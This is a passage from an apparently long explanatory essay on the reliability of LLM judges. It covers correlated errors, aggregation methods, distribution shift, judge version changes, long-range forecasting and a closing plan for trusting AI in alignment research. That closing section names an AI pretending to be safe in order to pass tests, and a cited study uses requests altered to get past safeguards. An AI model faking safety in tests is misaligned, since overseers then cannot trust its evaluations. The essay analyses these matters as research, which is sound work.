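Human annotators looked much more independent than the models. Kohli estimates 5.79 effective votes for them on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. These figures are out of ten labels rather than nine, drawn at random from the hundred for each item. With nine labels and the same correlations, they would be about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

A more serious problem is that the "correct" answer is the most common answer of these same people, so they can't all be wrong about an item. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the MNLI items. If most people misread a sentence, a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people share fewer mistakes than models do.

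Mistakes in an answer key make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose nine judges err independently on 10% of yes-or-no cases, and the key is wrong on 5% of cases. When the key is wrong, every judge who answers correctly is marked wrong. This produces a correlation of about 0.25 between any two judges' apparent errors, so the nine judges appear to provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

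But a bad answer key probably doesn't explain most of Kohli's result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models still had only 2.67 effective votes. They had 1.99 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses and doesn't use this kind of vote to set the correct answers.

### The same wrong option

If a question has several wrong answers, we can also check whether judges choose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

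The average model was right on 75% of the questions. If 15 models with that accuracy made errors independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. The argument is weak because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

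The questions caused some of the shared errors. A few of the hardest were about a document that the models had not received, and one was about a court ruling issued after they were trained. Another had a self-contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Adding more models would not correct the errors caused by the missing document, because the new models would not have it either.

Even models that are much better at a task may gain almost nothing from voting. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models compare answers to mathematics, science and general questions with a reference answer and mark them right or wrong. The ten possible juries of three from the five best judges had accuracies from 88.82% to 89.61%, and the best jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 89% of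 the time, would be right about 97% of the time.

Laddha and colleagues also let judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own. Every debate they tried was less accurate than its strongest judge alone. They suggest that a judge who is confidently wrong can talk another out of a correct verdict. A principal who wants judges to discuss a case should therefore record their separate verdicts first.

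### How shared errors mislead Dawid–Skene

Like the simpler agreement formula, the Dawid–Skene algorithm counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Suppose a panel has three copies of a model that is right 70% of the time and two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time. The algorithm will treat the copies' answers as the truth, so it will estimate the copies' accuracy at 100% and the independent judges' at 66%, even though the independent judges are right almost 99% of the time when they agree.

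A method that uses every judge's true error rates can still assign a probability near 1 to the wrong answer if it assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show this in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

A simple example shows how a milder version of this can happen. Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are harmful, and each of three judges flags 60% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a response that all three flag is 89% likely to be harmful. Now suppose that all three judges flag the harmless responses that mention weapons and no other harmless ones. If these make up 30% of the harmless responses, each judge has the same error rates as before, but three flags are now weaker evidence of harm than two. A response with three flags is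 only 42% likely to be harmful, while one with two is certain to be, because harmless responses never get exactly two.

Adding judges may not help either. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a model in which each judge is better than chance, but all of them sometimes become more likely to give the same wrong answer. In this model, a method that assumes the judges err independently still gets a fixed share of cases wrong, however many judges there are. A method that correctly uses the pattern of agreement makes almost no errors once the panel is large enough.

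The damage in practice can be much smaller than these examples suggest. Kohli found that Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of MNLI items, against 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On AlphaNLI, Dawid–Skene did slightly better, with 89.5% against 88.7%. Weighting the models by their accuracy on known answers also made little difference. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

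### Modelling the shared causes

Instead of assuming that shared causes don't exist, a principal can try to estimate them. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as a mixture of the true quality of a response and other influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers. For numerical scores, their method works as follows:

1. Measure how each pair of judges' scores move together after allowing for the other judges' scores.
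2. Separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality, and weight the judges by how strongly their scores reflect it.

The first two steps of the method don't require known answers. Its largest reduction in error across 12 benchmarks was 26.8%.

Step 3 is the weak point because CARE treats the strongest shared factor as quality by default. If all the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE's quality estimates will measure length instead. Zhao and colleagues recognise this danger, and one of their remedies is to use a small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality.

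CARE uses the scores to find the factors that judges share, so it doesn't need information about who made each model. The fact that the most correlated models came from different companies therefore isn't a strong reason for Kohli to doubt that methods like CARE can do much. Kohli did not test CARE, so it is unclear how much it would have improved that panel. But no method that uses only the verdicts can correct a mistake that every judge makes because the evidence is misleading.

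### Spending known answers on the whole panel

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) recommends that a principal with a few known answers keep the whole panel of judges and use those answers to calibrate its combined verdict, rather than to pick the best judges and drop the rest. Calibeating does much the same for a single forecaster. Calibrating the panel's verdict corrects the overconfidence that comes from counting shared opinions several times.

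Li proves that when judges are conditionally independent, a principal who knows exactly how to interpret each one can't do worse, on average, by hearing from another. The same is true of correlated judges, since the principal could always ignore the extra verdict. Li also shows that errors shrink exponentially as judges join the panel, but that result does depend on independence. A real principal, though, has to learn how to interpret the judges from limited data.

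Li compared the two approaches on four benchmarks with between 38 and 174 judges. Before calibration, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, for example, the top three judges were right 80.3% of the time and the whole panel 73.9%. After calibration, the whole panel usually gave better probabilities. On RewardBench, the panel did as well with 75 known answers as the top five judges with more than 300.

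These results need caution because the calibrated scores look too good. On JudgeBench, a plain majority vote was right about 70% of the time, but after calibration it supposedly gave the right answer a geometric mean probability of about 98%. It is hard to see how rescaling such a weak vote could achieve this unless something else revealed the right answers, such as their nearly always being listed first. Calibrating is still sensible, but the comparison of 75 answers with 300 is weak evidence for it.

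With many more known answers, a principal can also learn when to distrust the panel. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether passages from company accounts met particular accounting rules. People then labelled 8,837 passage-rule pairs on which the models disagreed. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, using the text of each pair and the models' verdicts as inputs. It scored 81.7% on weighted F1 (a measure of how well it identified each kind of answer), which was 14.6 points better than majority voting and also better than eleven methods that used no human labels.

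By reading the case, the classifier can learn that a model is biased on a certain kind of passage, which the votes alone may not show. But the other 11,161 pairs in the benchmark kept the label that all three models gave, so if the models made the same mistake on a pair, the benchmark records that mistake as the correct answer.

### Measuring a given panel

To find out how far to trust a panel's agreement, a principal should check a random sample of its own cases, including unanimous ones. The correct answers must come from a source that doesn't share the judges' likely mistakes. If several language models have approved a citation, for example, someone should open the cited work instead of asking another model.

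The most useful figure is usually the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong. The average correlation is a less direct guide, because two panels with the same correlation can differ in how often they are unanimously wrong. The principal should also calculate this share separately for each verdict. In the chatbot example, a unanimous flag is wrong 58% of the time and a unanimous pass about 8%.

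Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes became stable after about 200 to 300 items, but the models on that panel were wrong about a third of the time. If each judge errs in only 5% of cases, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 errors per judge, too few to show reliably which mistakes they share. Checking unanimous verdicts directly also takes many cases. On MNLI, 29 of 319 were wrong, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 13% for the error rate. If the principal finds no mistakes in 300 unanimous verdicts, the error rate is probably below 1%, but 1% is still 50 times the rate expected if the judges on Kohli's panel erred independently.

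## Do error rates hold when the cases change?

New cases may differ from the ones used to measure a judge's error rates. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*. How much of the old record remains useful depends on what has changed.

Take an online forum that uses an LLM judge to flag posts that break its rules. Any of these could happen after the forum has tested the judge:

- New members arrive who write longer posts.
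- The school holidays begin, and twice as many posts break the rules, in the usual ways.
- The forum bans advertising, which it used to allow.
- The supplier replaces the model behind the judge with a newer version.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the old record still provides |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Whether a given post breaks the rules | The success rate for each kind of post |
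| The base rate | What rule-breaking posts look like, and what harmless ones look like | Sensitivity and specificity |
| The relation between a post's features and its right answer | The judge's verdict on a given post | The verdicts, but not which of them are right |
| The judge | The posts and their right answers | A ready-made test for the new judge |

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the usual names: *covariate shift* for a change in the mix of cases, *prior probability shift* or *label shift* for a change in the base rate, and *concept shift* for a change in which answers are right.

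In practice the changes overlap. If long posts break the rules more often than short ones, a new mix of long and short posts also changes the base rate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists this combination as a separate type of shift. A forum that notices only that more posts break the rules therefore can't tell which part of its old record to rely on until it finds out what stayed the same.

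### When the base rate changes

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. For 1,000 posts, the results at two base rates are:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of passes that are right | 90% | 99.4% |

The judge's accuracy is 90% in both columns, and its error rate on each kind of post is also the same. But at the lower base rate there are so many harmless posts that the judge's mistakes on them outnumber its correct flags. A forum that tested the judge on a balanced set and then removed every flagged post would mostly remove harmless ones.

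This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as inherently stable "for all intents and purposes", though it says that they can vary. Other medical researchers think this is too optimistic. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein reported in 1978 that both rates could differ between groups of patients, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, and specificity on what other conditions the patients without the disease have.

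A judge's sensitivity and specificity usually change along with the base rate. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, say that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. If the forum's judge changed in the same way, to a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, 46% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 5%, rather than the 32% given by the textbook calculation. That calculation is still much better than assuming 90%, but it gives the principal only a rough estimate.

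### Correcting a count

Developers often use an LLM judge to estimate what share of another model's answers are correct. Here a positive verdict means that the judge passes the answer. If the true share is *θ*, the judge passes a share

q = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The second term counts the wrong answers that the judge passes by mistake. Solving for *θ* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

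θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with both rates at 0.9 passes 42% of answers, the corrected estimate is 0.32/0.8, or 40%. The formula estimates the base rate instead of taking it as an input, so it remains valid when only the base rate changes.

But suppose specificity has fallen to 0.8 without anyone noticing. The true share is then 0.22/0.7, or 31%. The developer can't detect this from the verdicts, because a 42% pass rate fits both explanations equally well.

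The correction also magnifies errors more when the judge is poor. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes 1.25 points if both rates are 0.9 and 5 points if both are 0.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another model. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right one. The answer key showed who was correct. On 717 biology questions, the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, were:

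| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with error rates from Qwen's answers | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Correcting with the reused error rates made an inaccurate estimate much worse, and the true accuracy fell well outside the 95% intervals. Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers, and 76.6% were actually correct. On Qwen's answers, the judge had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 39.5%. With those figures, the formula puts Gemma 3's accuracy at about 24%. The judge passed nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

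Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the intervals were more than 90 points wide. The best method Fiedler tried, PPI++, starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine that estimate. It put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead, at about 14 points.

Both models answered the same questions, so a developer who checked only the questions would have seen no shift. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this problem *transport failure*, where the style or length of a model's answers changes how the judge's scores relate to quality, even on identical prompts. Methods for handling such problems are still immature. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several corrections but leaves for future work both distribution shift and error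 rates that vary from case to case.

### Reweighting past cases

If only the mix of cases has changed, a principal can adjust the old record by counting each past case more or less heavily. Suppose the forum's judge is right about 98% of short posts and 70% of long ones. The test had 80 short posts and 20 long ones, which gives an accuracy of 92.4%. Now 70% of posts are long. Each past case gets the weight

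w = share of such cases now ÷ share of such cases in the test

Short posts get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and long ones 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The reweighted accuracy is 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 70%, or 78.4%.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on 20 posts. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is about 39. The 100 test cases give about as much precision as 39 cases drawn from the new mix.

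The method also assumes that length is the only difference that matters between the old and new posts. If the new long posts are sarcastic and the old ones were not, 70% is the wrong figure for the new ones. This is again the problem of choosing a reference class.

If the test had no long posts, the weight would be 0.7/0, and no calculation could show how the judge handles them. More test cases of the old kind wouldn't help. The principal would have to assume that the judge treats long posts like short ones, which is what the principal needed to find out.

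In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) show how easily this happens with real tasks. They asked 13 LLM judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight areas including mathematics, code and summarisation. They fitted a correction for over- or underconfidence in one area and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations. They prove that reweighting works exactly if a given case has the same chance of being correct in both areas and every kind of new case also occurs among the old ones.

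In an artificial test that met these conditions, reweighting lowered the average Brier score (counting one of the two outcomes) from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real tasks, it left the score at 0.362. A simple program could typically tell the old area's questions from the new area's perfectly, so no old question resembled the new ones more than any other did, and nearly all of them got the same weight. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, but this high figure reflects the nearly equal weights and doesn't show that the old questions matched the new ones well. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that a richer description of the questions might have found some overlap.

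### When the right answers change

Changing the relation between features and right answers does the most damage, and it can be undetectable from the verdicts alone. Afrin and Shihab construct an example in which a perfectly calibrated judge gives half of all answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. On the new cases the relation is reversed, so answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time, and vice versa. The judge still gives each rating to half of the answers, and half of all answers are still correct, but every probability is now wrong by 50 percentage points.

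They also prove that no method can rule this out using only old cases with known answers and new cases without them. Suppose all the new cases look identical, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The principal sees the same data either way. A guess of 50% is off by 25 points in both situations, and any other guess is further off in one of them. So the principal needs either known answers for new cases or a good reason to believe the relation hasn't changed.

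The forum that banned advertising has an easier problem, because it knows what changed. It can relabel its old test posts under the new rules and recount the judge's errors. If it also gives the judge new instructions, it has to rerun the judge on those posts, but it doesn't need new ones.

### How LLM judges do on new kinds of case

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench compares judges with human preferences, JudgeBench with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench with pairs of better and worse responses. More than half of the judges moved by at least four places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract puts the largest change at 14 places, but the results give this fall of 15.)

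Ranks exaggerate some of these changes, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench were so close together. The percentages are more informative:

| Agreement with the benchmark's labels | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |

A principal who tested both judges on MT-Bench would have thought them equally good, but on JudgeBench, Llama made nearly eight times as many errors as the other. This difference is partly due to a change in what counts as right, because the benchmarks measure different things.

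Results can be much worse in safety testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety judges, including LlamaGuard-3, on four models' responses to harmful requests, many of them altered to get past the models' safeguards. People labelled 6,642 responses. On a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures). On plainly worded requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% for one model's responses and 58% for another's. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful from the judges' verdicts was the least successful after correction for false flags.

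To save effort, the researchers had people label only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, so these figures leave out most of the obvious refusals. If a judge is right about all of 900 obvious refusals and 55% of 100 flagged responses, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The study is therefore consistent with the high accuracy that developers reported for these judges. But it shows that high overall accuracy is very weak evidence of accuracy on suspicious responses, which are the ones a safety tester cares about.

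In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested judges with software that rewrites responses, both in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, and in ways that should reverse it. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the judges gave the expected verdict on 72% of paraphrased responses but only 50% to 62% of reformatted ones. On FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety, the judges did worse on paraphrased responses (58%) than on reformatted ones (73% to 83%).

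This is weak evidence about any particular judge, because each benchmark supplied only 10 to 16 original items. The changes also don't explain every failure. On a set of student essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 38% of unaltered copies, compared with 35% to 53% of the reformatted versions. The method is still useful for a principal who knows how the new cases will differ, because the principal can test the effect of that difference before the cases arrive.

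### When the judge changes

A principal may also replace the judge, or it may be replaced without notice. A newer or larger version may not be clearly better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of the model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a clear improvement, both of them between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. Going from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one dataset, but on another, accuracy went from 78% to 77%.

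A new version can also apply a different standard. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The average grade shifted between the older and newer model in all five pairs compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 on average, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its pupils' grades would have dropped sharply even if their writing hadn't changed.

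A shift in a judge's average score is fairly easy to correct, but Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a change that recalibration could not repair. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a reviewer of research proposals, it gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could still distinguish good code from bad. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating a new judge if its scores have all moved together, rescoring everything if the order has changed, and not using the judge if it gives nearly everything the same score.

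The old cases are useful here because their right answers haven't changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled cases into the stream the judge scores. Because these cases are fixed, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li's method detected a real version change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product under test. Sunkavalli estimates that rescoring 20 fixed essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest, 19 points, would need about 100 essays.

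A fixed set of cases can't show that new cases have become different. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with people solely because the cases change. The judge's scores on the fixed set would stay the same.

### Do stronger judges degrade less?

It is partly true that these failures mostly concern weak or old judges. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. When the two answers swapped places, these two models reversed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, whereas most judges in the consistency test did so more often. Yang and colleagues also found that the more accurate of their eight judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, though the strongest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

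Stronger judges do seem to make fewer mistakes on new cases, but their old error rates may not remain accurate. A judge whose accuracy falls from 98% to 94% has lost only four points, yet it makes three times as many errors. A principal who relies on the old 2% error rate will greatly underestimate how many errors get through.

The evidence on this second point is less favourable. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B judged both models' answers better than Mistral Large did, but its quality, measured by sensitivity + specificity − 1, differed more between the two models (by 0.35, against 0.29 for Mistral Large). Afrin and Shihab found that stronger judges gave better probabilities before any correction, but that one common correction fitted on old tasks made those probabilities worse on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, this correction raised the Brier score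 by 0.052. Fitting the same correction on 16 cases from the new task instead lowered the score by 0.052. They call the trend suggestive because it rests on few judges.

Price is a poor guide to strength. In the tests by Dev and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick did as well as or better than much more expensive judges on most benchmarks, though the tests had so few items that the differences could be luck. Models much stronger than any of these now exist and may well be steadier, but a principal should check that on its own cases.

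### What would justify reusing an old error rate

The principal should first confirm that the judge hasn't changed, by having it rescore some fixed cases, and then check whether the new cases resemble the old ones. If neither people nor a simple program can tell the two sets apart, that is good evidence that the mix of cases hasn't changed much. If they can tell the sets apart every time, reweighting will probably fail.

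Similar cases can still have different right answers, so the principal also needs a random sample of new cases with known answers, though some new cases can't be checked at all. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends testing whether the old calibration's average error is zero on each new system. This test is sensible for someone who wants only an average. But the reversed judge in Afrin and Shihab's example would pass it because its errors cancel out, so a principal who acts on individual verdicts should check each kind of verdict separately.

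Failing to find a difference in error rates is weak evidence that they held if the sample is small. Suppose a judge used to be right 90% of the time and is now right 80% of the time. With 50 fresh cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the principal has about a 56% chance of noticing the drop. With 100 cases, the chance is 87%. In Fiedler's mathematics test, neither judge's quality differed significantly between the two models, yet reusing the error rates still put Qwen 6 to 9 points ahead with high confidence when the models were almost equal.

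A few fresh answers are often better used to make a new estimate than to decide whether to keep the old one. In Afrin and Shihab's main test, a simple correction fitted on 16 answers from the new area made the judge's probabilities worse in 9% of combinations. The same correction fitted on the old area made them worse in 13%, and a more flexible one in 34%.

When the cases change, the principal can still use the old record through partial pooling, which starts from the old rate and adjusts it as results on the new cases come in. The old rate should be weighted as if it came from many cases if the judge's success rate has stayed nearly the same through several earlier changes, and from only a few if the judge has never faced a change.

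## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to tasks nobody can check?

A few newly checked answers are often enough to correct an old error rate, but for some tasks none are available. A *checkable task* is one whose result the principal can compare with ground truth at acceptable cost and soon enough to use the answer. Translating a document is checkable, but estimating the chance of a nuclear war this century is not, because the outcome will be known too late for anyone who has to act on the estimate now.

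Suppose an adviser is right about 95% of checkable questions. The principal thinks there is a 70% chance that this skill carries over to uncheckable questions, and expects the adviser to be right about only 60% of them if it doesn't. The adviser's estimated reliability on an uncheckable question is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60%, or 84.5%. Testing the adviser on another thousand checkable questions would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not improve the 70% estimate. For that, the principal needs evidence that similar skill has carried over before, or a good argument that it should.

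### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Forecasting can provide some of this evidence, because a question nobody could check in 1997 may have an answer today. But long records are scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment takes at least ten years and that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few examples.

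In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. After 25 years, the answer was "yes" to 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

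Some of the forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The table gives their Brier scores, calculated on one of the two outcomes. Lower scores are better. The "base rate" rows show the score for using the true frequency of change as the forecast for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
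|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than the generalists at every time horizon, and their advantage didn't come only from predicting it more often. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

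Specialists had no advantage on border forecasts. Both groups beat the base rate by about a third at five years but only by about a tenth at 25. A principal who had checked only the five-year forecasts would have seen real skill, but most of it was gone at 25 years.

The nuclear result depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved "yes" after five years. The significance tests count the same country at three horizons as three separate cases, although anyone who was right about North Korea at 10 years was very likely to be right at 25. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and their scale had no option between 0% and 10%, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and warn against sweeping conclusions. Their study is decent evidence that some skill can last 25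 years, but it doesn't show which kinds of skill will.

They also fit a curve to the scores to extend the trend beyond 25 years. On this curve, nuclear specialists would still do better after a century than someone who always says 50%, while border forecasters would lose that advantage after about 50 years. But the curve is based on only three horizons, too few to tell whether it would keep the same shape for another 75 years.

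The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Generalists | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No nuclear war broke out in the first 25 years, so the specialists have better scores. But their average forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.89, and the generalists' gave it 0.82. The outcome was therefore only about 1.09 times as likely on the specialists' forecast, which is almost no evidence about who understood the risk better. If a war had broken out, the generalists would have scored better. The two groups also nearly agree about the next 75 years, so knowing which one to trust would hardly change the estimate.

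One feature of a long-range forecast can be checked immediately, which is whether it fits the same person's shorter forecasts. If the risk in each period is *f* and the periods are independent, the risk over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A constant risk of 11% per 25 years gives 37% over a century, close to the specialists' 40%. The generalists' 18% gives 55%, well above their 42%. This check is rough because it applies the formula to group averages. The generalists may have believed that the risk would fall, or they may not have thought it through. Passing the check is a sign of consistency rather than reliability, because a forecaster who is wrong about the first 25 years can extend the mistake consistently to 100 years.

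### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity. Some questions would resolve within a few years, while others ran to 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

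Forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

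This result leaves open whether near-term skill carries over, because the study compares accuracy on one set of questions with opinions about another. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Accurate forecasters might disagree about extinction because skill at short-range questions doesn't help with that subject, or because it does help but 38 questions are too few to identify the skilled forecasters well. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.15, and luck in the accuracy scores would make a real correlation look smaller. Even a strong correlation would have helped only a principal who already believed that the skill carries over.

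A principal could look only at the questions about AI, where the two groups differed more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (a mathematics benchmark) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (a reading test) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

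All four outcomes depend on how fast AI was improving, so someone who merely expected fast progress would have done well on every one. If the outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Because they are related, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and a single one of them favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4. Expecting fast progress is also different from knowing whether it will end in disaster. It would be reasonable to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of AI progress, but these questions are weak evidence about the accuracy of their extinction estimates.

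Near-term questions can help show which of two groups is right only if the groups expect different answers. If people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who don't both give an event a 30% chance by 2030, its outcome won't favour either group. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked 22 people from both groups to search for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their beliefs the most. The concerned participants gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. To raise a sceptic's estimate to 20%, events would have to be about 200 times as likely on the concerned view as on the sceptical one, and few events before 2030 could be that informative.

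### Extending trust in small steps

The same problem arises for companies that want AI systems to do *alignment research*, which is work on making AI pursue the goals people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the general plan. Humans and an AI system study the next system and estimate the probability that it is safe. If they judge it safe enough, the company deploys it and it helps assess the one after that, with humans doing less of the work at each stage. Nobody can check such an estimate by deploying a dangerous system and waiting to see what it does.

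The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer put forward a version of this plan in 2025. He suggested that human researchers should aim to build an AI that can safely replace them and leave superintelligence to that AI. It would have to be at least as capable as the people it replaces, and at least as trustworthy. One of his tests for capability is to remove recent research from the AI's training data and see whether the AI can rediscover the results. His main argument for trust goes roughly as follows:

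1. In tests, the AI behaves at least as safely as human researchers.
2. It is not pretending to be safe in order to pass.
3. Its next task is only slightly different from the tests.
4. Safe behaviour usually carries over to slightly different tasks unless something is deliberately making the tests misleading.
5. So the AI will probably behave safely on the next task, which can include testing a successor for a slightly harder one.

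Clymer imagined an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. Many copies of it together build and check a simulation of six months' work, which leads to a simulation of a year's work, and so on. Eight doublings would turn three months into 64 years.

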